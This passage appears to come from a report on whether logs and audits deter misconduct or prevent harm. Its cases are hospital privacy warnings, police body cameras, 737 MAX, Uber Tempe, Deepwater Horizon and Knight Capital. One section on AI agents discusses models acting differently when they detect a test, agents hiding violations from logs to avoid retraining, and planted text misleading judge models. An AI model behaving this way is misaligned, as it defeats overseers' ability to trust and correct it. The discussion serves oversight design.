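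All 444 employees had already broken the rule once while the monitoring system was running, so the existence of the log had not deterred them. The trial can't show how many of their colleagues it did deter. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as before, which means the warning mostly stopped people from returning to a file they had already seen. In the terms of the first section, the warning steered later behaviour but did not prevent the first breach of privacy.

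The paper calls the trial nonrandomized but says that the hospital selected the warned employees at random, and its methods section contains a sentence about Medicaid costs that seems to belong to a different study. One author worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. The difference between 2 and 40 per cent is far too large to be chance, but a repeat of the trial at another hospital would be useful.

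Police body cameras also produce a detailed record of behaviour, and many people hoped they would restrain both officers and civilians. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this with 2,224 officers in Washington, DC, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and none to the other 1,035, and followed both groups for at least seven months. The officers largely kept to their assignments. Those assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and those assigned none uploaded about 14, presumably with borrowed or wrongly issued cameras.

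The cameras had no detectable effect on any outcome. The best estimate was an increase of 74 use-of-force incidents per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, so the data are compatible with anything from about 97 fewer incidents to 245 more. The estimates for civilian complaints and disorderly conduct arrests were also too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Yokum and colleagues considered whether officers without cameras had behaved better because they worked alongside officers who had them, and whether passers-by already filmed so much on their phones that another camera made no difference. They found no support for either explanation in further checks, but could not rule out either.

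*Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel and colleagues, 2016) pooled ten trials and, as in Washington, found no average effect on the use of force. However, the average may hide differences between departments. A later review of 30 studies, summarised by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, suggests that cameras may reduce force where departments limit officers' discretion to switch them on and off. Recording is a weaker deterrent when officers can interrupt it.

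Officers may also have good reason to believe that nobody will watch. Arnold Ventures' *Evaluating Implementation & Impact of Automated Body-Camera Review on Officers’ Professionalism*, which describes a trial the foundation funded, notes that departments review only a small percentage of their footage. FOX 7 Austin's *City audit shows APD supervisors are not reviewing body camera footage* reports the same problem in Austin. Even when someone does watch, the officer may face no consequences. A camera recorded the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on people's necks three years before he murdered George Floyd in the same way. The reporter Eric Umansky told PBS that supervisors had watched that footage at the time. His investigation for ProPublica found that departments across the country frequently failed to discipline or fire officers whose abuse was on camera.

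The Washington officers with cameras were therefore probably in much the same position as the hospital employees who received no email. They produced a detailed record and had little sign that anyone was reading it. The trial did not vary how much footage supervisors watched, so it did not test this explanation.

For six months, a police department in Aurora, Colorado, used AI software to review every minute of body-camera footage from 220 officers. According to The Denver Post's *Aurora police ended AI review of body cameras*, outside researchers found that incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57 per cent. The newspaper had only an executive summary of the research. Bad language is also easier to give up than unjustified force. The contract cost $250,000 for a year, and the city let it expire before the results came out.

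More monitoring may not always strengthen the threat, though. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey at a medical centre in Taiwan, found that the certainty of sanctions had less influence on employees' intention to comply when they felt more closely monitored. The survey used a convenience sample and measured intentions rather than behaviour, so it is much weaker evidence than the trials.

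### Logs and intruders

In computer security, logs are routine and intruders know it. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly report from Google's security company Mandiant, covers its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. The median was 122 days in cases of espionage and in cases where North Korean IT workers had obtained jobs under false identities.

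The victims' staff were the first to find evidence of the attack in 52 per cent of cases. An outside party, such as another company or the police, reported it first in 34 per cent. In the remaining 14 per cent the attackers disclosed the attack themselves, usually because they wanted a ransom. Nearly half of these organisations learned of the attack from someone else, even though their own systems may have recorded parts of it.

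These figures describe Mandiant's cases and can't be generalised to all break-ins. They exclude organisations that handle an attack themselves and those that haven't yet noticed one. The second omission probably makes the typical delay look shorter than it is.

Logs can also be deleted before anyone reads them. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, lasted an average of 393 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90. In such a case, the entries showing how the intruder got in would have been gone for about ten months by the time anyone looked for them. Some intruders erase logs themselves. Others act too quickly for any person reading the logs to keep up. When one criminal group broke in and passed its access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handover was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022.

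Deterrence has little effect on such people. A foreign spy who expects an investigator to read the log in four months, and who will never face trial in the victim's country, has an L close to zero. In such a case, the log mainly helps the victim find out what happened and close the security gap.

### Could the threat of a check deter an AI agent?

The trials suggest that deterrence works only on an actor that expects detection, wants to avoid the penalty and can change its behavior. The Brazilian mayors met all three conditions, at least in part. An AI agent might meet some of them, but each condition works differently for a program than for a person.

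An agent can expect detection only if something in its training or current input indicates that someone will check. In 2025 and 2026, AI developers and outside researchers reported that advanced models can often tell a test from real use. Some models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and in some experiments models broke rules less often when they wrote this. A model's behaviour can therefore depend on signs that someone is watching, as deterrence requires. The findings also make good behaviour in tests less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may act differently outside it.

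These findings don't establish whether expecting someone to read a log next week affects a model in the same way as suspecting that it is being tested now. A model that doesn't expect to be caught may still behave well in a test because training has rewarded good answers to tasks that look like tests. It is also unclear what models assume about being observed during ordinary work, since they may take observation into account without writing about it.

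Researchers could test this more directly than Olken could. They could run the same agent on the same tasks thousands of times with identical logs, and vary only the stated chance that a person will read them, say between 4 and 100 per cent. It would be hard to make this statement credible. Olken had auditors visit one village in each subdistrict early on, to show the others that the threat was real. An agent that starts each session without memory of earlier ones has no such experience. Its operator can write "a person reviews every action" into its instructions whether or not that is true, and an attacker can plant a text that claims the opposite. A false claim of administrator approval misled Ray's judge models, so a planted text might work easily too.

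It is harder to establish whether an agent minds a sanction, since it has no salary or liberty to lose. An operator can withdraw its permissions, shut it down or retrain the model, but it is unclear whether the prospect of any of these affects what current models do. If it does, an agent that acts to avoid retraining has a reason to obey the rules, but also a reason to keep its violations out of the log. The officials in Java responded to the audits in both ways, stealing less but hiring more relatives.

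Retraining can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent is indifferent to it. If reviewers find violations in the logs and developers train the model against them, later versions may commit fewer. This steering works only on the violations that reviewers find. Training doesn't penalise violations missing from the log, so it could end up favouring those over the visible ones.

The last condition, the ability to change course, fails for many of the mistakes that agents make. The agent in the customer email revealed B's address because its search returned two files, not because it had weighed the benefit against the risk of being caught. In the Brazilian data this would count as mismanagement, which the audits did not reduce. If an attacker's planted instruction had caused the leak, audits would have had to deter the attacker, who may be as far out of reach as Mandiant's intruders.

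A hospital employee who receives a warning email at night still remembers it a month later, but an AI agent warned in one session may have no trace of the warning in the next, even if the warning worked at the time. A thousand copies of the agent running at the same time will not learn of it unless someone adds it to their instructions or shared memory. Once someone does, it reaches all of them at once, which no hospital can achieve with its staff.

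Programs can also read agents' logs far more completely than supervisors watch police footage, which removes one of the main obstacles to making audits a credible threat. But companies have to set up these programs and respond to what they find, and in the incidents of 2026 the logs were not always read in time.

Audits are more likely to deter the people who deploy agents than the agents. Deployers can expect an audit, have money and reputations to lose, and can decide what the agent may do. A company that believes a regulator will read its logs and fine it for leaks has a reason to replace the search by surname before any customer complains. It would have much less reason if the regulator rarely read them, or read them and only asked for better paperwork. In either case, the threat affects the agent only through the permissions, rules and gates that the company sets.

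## Accident investigations in which the warning had been recorded

The audits in the previous section changed behaviour where people expected someone to read a record and act on it. Accident investigations show in more detail how people can record a warning, and even read it, without stopping the next flight or test drive. Aircraft, test cars and drilling rigs carry many instruments, and officials can demand documents and question witnesses after a disaster, so their reports can often establish who had which information and when.

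### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2019

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air had sent false readings. Software called MCAS responded by pushing the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had not told pilots that the software existed.

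The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account of what followed. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. The report's judgements are often harsh, but most of the dates below come from directives, presentations and public statements that it cites. The regulator in the table is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

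| Date | What the data or analysis showed | What Boeing or the FAA did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2018 | Indonesian investigators had indicated that the aircraft received false sensor data | Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that pointed crews to an existing emergency procedure |
| 7 November | Boeing's analysis showed that one faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands | The FAA ordered crews to follow that procedure |
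| 3–11 December | FAA staff estimated more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS | An FAA review board in Seattle considered the estimate, and the aircraft kept flying |
| 14 February 2019 | Evidence about MCAS had been building up inside the FAA | The FAA's head of safety described the crash to two committee leaders as a "one-off" |
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 157 on board | |
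| 12 March | Several other countries had grounded the aircraft | The FAA announced that it had no basis for doing so |
| 13 March | Boeing showed the FAA that the two flights had followed similar paths | The FAA grounded the fleet at 3 p.m. |

Investigators took about a week to find the false sensor data. The FAA grounded the fleet the same day Boeing called, within a few hours. Nearly all the rest of the four and a half months between the first crash and the grounding was spent deciding what to do.

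The December estimate looks like an obvious reason to ground the aircraft. It put the death toll at more than 2,900 over 30 years, in a fleet that would grow to 4,800 aircraft. The committee points out that this amounts to one fatal crash every two years. However, the fleet in service at the time was much smaller. Spreading 15 crashes evenly over the fleet's lifetime gives a rough rate:

4,800 aircraft × 30 years / 15 crashes = 9,600 aircraft-years per crash

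For the 387 aircraft in service by March 2019, that means one crash in about 25 years. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019, so on these figures the chance of another crash before then was a little over 2 per cent. That is a very high risk for a known defect in an airliner, but the low percentage may help explain why officials thought they could wait.

The estimate assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to react properly when MCAS activated by mistake. At one in ten, the same calculation would give about a one in five chance of a crash before July. Boeing had evidence against the lower figure. In late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, compared with the four seconds expected under FAA guidance, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing noted the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018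 but could find no record of having told the FAA.

The aircraft's short history was another reason for doubt. Airlines had flown the MAX for 17 months before the Lion Air crash and by then had about 240, so the fleet had completed at most 340 aircraft-years. Although one crash is weak evidence about a rate, and the FAA's staff expected pilots to do better after the November directive, 340 aircraft-years is far fewer than 9,600.

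The directive was an attempt to influence later flights, and it left out information that pilots could have used. An early draft mentioned MCAS, but the FAA removed the name because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse crews in an emergency. Boeing's bulletin didn't mention MCAS either. It also listed an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors, but the alert worked on fewer than one in five MAX aircraft because of a software fault Boeing had known about since August 2017.

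It is unclear whether the analysis reached anyone with the power to ground the fleet. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told committee staff that he was not familiar with its details. The FAA would not tell the committee who in its leadership had known of the estimate. Bahrami defended the decision to let the planes keep flying by saying that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them to do certain things. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the months between the crashes.

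The regulators also responded differently to incomplete evidence. By 12 March, authorities in China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany, among others, had grounded the MAX, although the FAA said none of them had supplied data that justified doing so. The FAA let the aircraft fly until someone could show it was unsafe. A gate, by contrast, holds an action until it is released. Under the FAA's approach, a record could protect passengers only after someone had used it to make a convincing case that the aircraft was unsafe.

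When the FAA did act, it still lacked the data recorder from the Ethiopian flight. The new evidence was refined satellite data on the aircraft's path and a part from the wreckage that showed the wing flaps had been retracted. MCAS activates only when the flaps are retracted.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States but does not regulate the companies involved. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the software's log.

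| Seconds before impact | What the software logged | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object, either standing still or driving along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Continued |
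| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency | Suppressed braking for one second, without an alert |
| 0.2 | The emergency continues | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph | Returned control to the operator |

The software detected the woman early but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. A newly detected "unknown object" had no history of movement, so the software treated it as standing still. Investigators could use the earlier positions, which were still in the log, to trace her steady progress across the road, but the software driving the car could not use them in its decisions.

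Uber had programmed the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected dangers that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous too. If, after the delay, full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed not to brake hard even to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

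The car, a Volvo, also had its own collision warning and emergency brakes. Uber's software switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own system active. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors, but in a separate test on a closed course in Britain, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Volvo's system had far less detailed data than Uber's, but it would probably have saved her life.

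Nobody could have read the log during those 5.6 seconds. Only the operator could have acted, and the logged information could have reached her in time only as an alert. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car. Earlier in the trip, the operator had taken control three seconds after the software sounded an alert that it was about to disengage, so an alert at the first detection might have been just early enough. But at that point the software had logged only a vehicle outside the car's path, and an operator who heard an alert for every such vehicle would soon ignore them.

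### The person in the seat

Uber had also installed a camera that filmed the operator. During the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. Supervisors could have used such recordings to correct her before the crash, but they told investigators that they rarely reviewed them, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever looked at hers.

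After the crash, the recordings became evidence against her. KQED, a public broadcaster in California, described footage released by the Tempe police that showed her looking back and forth between the road and something inside the car. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the software's display. The display's log showed no interaction at that time, and records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the drive. In this respect the records served the purpose of an audit log, since without them investigators might have accepted her explanation.

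By law, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, but its statement of probable cause begins with the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against inattention; the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and the state's lax oversight of testing. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

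The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even with little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

Her argument only partly fits Tempe. The operator had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. But Uber had given the operator a task that people are known to do badly. People monitoring a machine tend to pay less attention the more reliably it works. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars.

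The Lion Air pilots fit the argument better. Boeing and the FAA put much of the blame on them, although nobody had told them about MCAS, the software they were fighting. In November 2018, Boeing officials told a pilots' union that they had designed MCAS and the trained pilot to work together as one system, which made the pilot the backup for a function Boeing had not disclosed.

The choice of what to record also affects who gets the blame. A camera in the car records an operator's eyes for the whole trip, but there is no comparable record of the meetings in which managers decide to remove her colleague or switch off automatic braking. The NTSB found those decisions because it had the time and authority to ask about them. A company that investigates its own AI agent may look only at the log. If an employee approved the agent's email one second before it went out, the log will contain that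 employee's name, but it may not show who decided that one person should approve 400 emails an hour.

### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

The crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon had much longer to act than the Uber operator, who had seconds. On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the rig, killing eleven people. The crew had been preparing to leave the well and had pumped in cement to keep oil and gas out. Earlier that evening, they tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well, which would have stayed low if the cement had held. Instead, the pressure rose again on one gauge, though a second line showed no pressure. The crew and the managers on board accepted an explanation for the rise that investigators later rejected, and they declared the test a success.

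The crew then began to replace the heavy drilling fluid, whose weight had been holding back the oil and gas, with lighter seawater. For about 45 minutes before the first explosion, the pressure data contained signs that the well was flowing. Screens on the rig displayed the data, and a contractor sent them to shore in real time, so investigators could still study them after the rig sank. The crew was busy with several tasks at once and did not recognise the signs in time. Nobody on shore seems to have been responsible for watching the data for such signs that evening.

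The last remaining way to stop the well was the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed that can close around the drill pipe or cut through it. The crew began to close it only after drilling fluid had started to spill onto the rig. By then gas had passed the valves, and closing them could not stop that gas from reaching the rig. The crew could have sent the flow overboard, which might have reduced the danger, but they directed it into equipment on the rig that could not handle so much gas. After the explosion, the blades meant to cut the pipe and seal the well failed, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

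A trained person watching the pressure from shore would probably have had time to telephone the rig. Of the three cases, Deepwater Horizon therefore best supports the view that better use of a record could have prevented a disaster while it was developing. Prevention would have required someone with the job of watching, the skill to interpret the pressure and the authority to stop the work. Sending more data to an office where nobody was watching would not have helped.

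### Control over the next flight

Supporters of record-keeping can answer that records are mainly valuable after an accident. Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and investigators have used them for decades to find faults in aircraft, procedures and training. Many airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights. If they find that crews often approach a certain runway too fast, they can change the training or the procedure before anyone crashes. The records don't rescue a flight already in trouble, but they give the airline some control over later ones.

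Uber's changes after Tempe show how this works in practice. It stopped testing on public roads the next day, and when it resumed nine months later it had made these changes, among others:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of a collision.
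- Volvo's warning and emergency brakes stayed on, because engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars and had settled which system's braking commands took priority.
- A second operator returned to the car.
- A new camera system detected when the operator in the driver's seat looked away from the road for several seconds, and immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor.

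The last change turned a rarely viewed record into a monitor that could influence the drive while it was still under way. The old camera had already captured where the operator was looking, but any response came weeks later, if at all. The new system cut that delay to seconds.

Uber also ran its September 2018 software in a simulation of the crash. The software detected the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began to brake more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her. Engineers had improved the software with this crash in mind, so the simulation does not show how well it would handle a different crash. Uber limited its new road tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which makes almost any crash easier to avoid.

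It is hard to say how many lives flight recorders and routine flight-data analysis have saved. Flying has become far safer over the past half-century, but airlines introduced data analysis in the same decades as more reliable engines, better simulators and automatic warnings of high ground. A clean estimate would require comparing similar airlines with and without the analysis, but airlines that adopt it early probably differ in other ways too. The individual fixes are well documented, and it would be surprising if they had no effect, but the overall fall in accidents does not measure how much the records contributed.

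The benefit also depends on conditions that aviation meets unusually well. Many nearly identical aircraft are in service, so a fault found in one can be corrected in hundreds of others. At the time of the second crash, 59 airlines were flying the 737 MAX. Aircraft designs also change slowly. Investigators can take a year or more to establish the lessons of a crash (the final report on the Lion Air accident took a full year), and those lessons are useful only if the aircraft then in service still resemble the one that crashed.

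Someone must also be able to compel the fix. The FAA could ground every MAX in the United States with a single order, and in August 2020 it proposed requiring new flight-control software. The NTSB has no such power. After the Tempe crash, it could only recommend that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, impose a requirement on companies that test automated driving systems. NHTSA acknowledged the recommendation in a letter (NHTSA, 2020). In Arizona, the governor had the state suspend Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

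A lesson may also fail to reach the organisation that needs it. After a crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had urged six makers of partly automated consumer cars to develop better ways of detecting when drivers stop paying attention. Uber, which was testing its own system, was not among them. Its operators faced the same problem of attention, but its cars had no such detection at the time of the Tempe crash.

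The 737 MAX met all these conditions after the first crash, since hundreds of identical aircraft were flying, their design was stable and a regulator could ground them, but the second crash still happened. These conditions make it possible to learn from a record, but whoever has the power to intervene must still decide to use it.

Copies of one AI agent can be more alike than any two aircraft, so a single log may reveal a fault that affects all of them, and an operator can change their instructions within minutes. But developers may replace a model within months, and the same model behaves differently when a company gives it other tools and permissions. A lesson from one deployment may therefore be out of date by the time investigators have established it, or may not apply to other deployments.

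### Accidents that leave no report

Official investigations usually begin after a crash, an explosion or a death. If a drilling crew closes a valve in time because of a pressure reading, no commission writes a report about it. Someone who reads only accident reports can therefore wrongly conclude that people nearly always ignore recorded warnings.

The reports contain some evidence of warnings that worked. The Uber operator responded to one alert within three seconds, but this is public only because she was involved in a fatal crash 19 minutes later. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, and nobody has published how often an operator took over in time on those trips. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents in which Uber's test cars were driving themselves, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, so they are weak evidence of how often warnings worked.

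Case reports are better evidence of how warnings fail than of how often they fail. The FAA's estimate, the software's lost history and the pressure data on the rig show three different points at which a record can fail to lead to control, and one clear case is enough to establish each one. To find out how common such failures are, researchers would have to sample recorded warnings, including those that no accident followed, and trace each to its outcome. Airlines hold roughly this kind of data from routine flights but keep much of it confidential.

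Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found through video checks that 18 operators had used their phones while in charge of a car. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Some of those decisions may have prevented a crash like the one in Tempe, but no investigation could establish which.

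## Stock markets: rules that record trades and rules that block them

Stock markets allow a broader comparison than investigations of single disasters, because US regulators have introduced both rules that record orders and rules that block them, for the same markets and partly in response to the same event. Trading programs also act faster than people can read, as AI agents do.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

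On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day, or about 9 per cent. A few shares in large companies sold for a cent each.

Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, and of the futures regulator took nearly five months, until 30 September, to publish a full reconstruction. They found that a fund's program had sold futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion in an already unsettled market, at a pace based on trading volume regardless of price. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London whose fake orders, they said, had also contributed to the crash.

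The records made this work slow. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators had to combine data from many separate sources, which was cumbersome and prone to error.

The fall in the futures market ended much sooner. At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and prices then steadied and began to rise. The pause may not have been the only reason for the recovery, but it didn't depend on anyone knowing why prices were falling. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could still do this because in 2010 shares and money changed hands three business days after a trade.

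### One database and two kinds of gate

Twenty days after the 2010 crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Exchanges and brokers report when an order arrives, where they send it, and whether they change, cancel or execute it. The system links these reports into a history of each order across all markets. The SEC first proposed reporting in real time, but the rule it adopted in 2012 gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day. A regulator who relies on the database therefore can't stop a faulty program on the day it runs. The exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was fully in place.

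The market-access rule took much less time. The SEC had proposed it in January 2010, before the crash, and adopted it that November. Brokers had to comply with parts of it from July 2011 and with the rest from the end of November 2011. The rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to stop an order before it leaves the firm if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a plainly wrong price or size, or looks like a duplicate. If a broker has set a customer's limit at $50 million and the customer already has $48 million outstanding, the controls should block an order for another $3 million. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

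Exchanges apply price bands to orders, whoever sent them. US exchanges introduced the present system in 2013, after a simpler version in 2010. For a large company's share, the band usually extends 5 per cent either side of its average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade the share below $47.50 or above $52.50. If sellers are still offering it at $47.50 after 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

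| | Consolidated Audit Trail | Market-access rule | Price bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Records and links orders and trades | Requires brokers to block faulty or excessive orders | Prevent trades far from recent prices and pause trading |
| When it acts | From the next trading day | Before an order leaves the broker | At the moment of trading |
| Cost | $156 million budgeted for 2026 | Each broker pays for its own controls | Exchanges run the system, and traders bear the delays |
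| Known effect | Regulators can follow an order across markets, but nobody has measured how much misconduct this deters | Works only where brokers have built adequate controls | Rule out the most extreme prices, but can halt trading too often |

The drawbacks of the bands became clear on 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening and the system halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Most of the halts were in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders value such a fund by the prices of the shares it holds, so a halt in some of those shares makes the fund harder to price, and a halt in the fund itself keeps out buyers who might have supported its price. Exchanges have since changed how trading resumes after a halt.

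### The audit trail's position in 2026

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much, because trading had grown far more than expected. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system received 154 trillion events in 2024. At 2024 volume, the 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million events, compared with about $3.80 in the original estimate.

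Exchanges and regulators have since cut the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* gives a 2025 forecast of roughly $196 million after a round of savings, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

Brokers have also fought over who should pay. On 25 July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order as arbitrary but left the database intact, as the law firm Sidley explains in *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The exchanges then funded the system from reserves they had collected under the old order. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new arrangement that splits the cost into three equal shares: one for the exchanges and the self-regulatory body FINRA, one for buyers' brokers, and one for sellers' brokers. Brokers' contributions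 under this arrangement end after 31 March 2028.

The trading firm Citadel Securities and the American Securities Association challenged this arrangement within days. In its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026), the industry group SIFMA asked the court for permission to support both the challenge and a request to suspend the order. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all.

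On 20 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the database and pay for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says that exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information, and that their current duties continue in the meantime. Traders would probably still bear much of the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges, which tend to pass them on. An earlier report on the plan, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*, said changes were unlikely before late 2027.

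The database has also become less complete. Since January 2026, the SEC has no longer required it to include customers' names, addresses or years of birth, largely to protect their privacy. Regulators can still link a customer's trades through a coded identifier, but they have to ask the broker separately who the customer is. This is a reasonable tradeoff for most customers' privacy, but it adds another step between the record and any decision about a particular trader.

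### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, eight months after the market-access rule took full effect, its software sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs how this happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

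The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had included a counter that stopped the small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

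In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a trading scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to delete. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

Knight had a warning of the problem on the eighth server before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., orders for early trading caused an internal system to email Knight staff the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the harm began at the 9:30 opening. The emails were accurate, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. According to the SEC, a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented everything that followed.

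After the opening, customer orders reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg, which now had no counter to stop it when an order was complete. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the server kept buying after it had bought them. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the order was complete, but that record never reached the program sending the orders. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares that it had sold without owning them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

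### What each minute cost

If an action does harm at a constant rate r, and T is the time to intervene, the total harm is

H = r × T

Knight lost about $460 million in 45 minutes, so r was about $10.2 million a minute.

| Time until the orders stop | Loss at a constant rate |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million |

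By this calculation, stopping after 5 minutes would have saved Knight about $409 million. But the rate was almost certainly not constant, partly because Knight's staff made the problem worse. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. They presumably suspected the new code because it was the latest change. Orders reaching those servers then turned on Power Peg there too.

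The SEC's order does not give the time of this attempt. Suppose that it came after 30 minutes and that all eight servers then did as much harm as the first one had. The loss would be

30r + 15 × 8r = 150r

If this equals $460 million, the loss during the first half hour was about $3.1 million a minute, and stopping after 5 minutes would have limited it to about $15 million. These invented numbers illustrate why $51 million may be too high. Large positions are also harder to sell without moving the price, so a position built in 5 minutes would probably have cost less than a ninth of the final loss.

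At the opening, Knight's senior staff saw from the record that large positions were building up in an internal account. They spent the rest of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while the system kept sending orders. Knight had no procedure for halting the program when it behaved strangely, and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the system first would have let the staff search for the fault without adding to the loss, although it would also have interrupted legitimate customer orders.

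The screen they were watching showed positions but not the limits on them, sent no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, fast enough to pass the limit in less than a second. A $2 million block might have been too strict for normal business, but even a $100 million block would have stopped the orders in well under a minute.

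### Having the rule and having the gate

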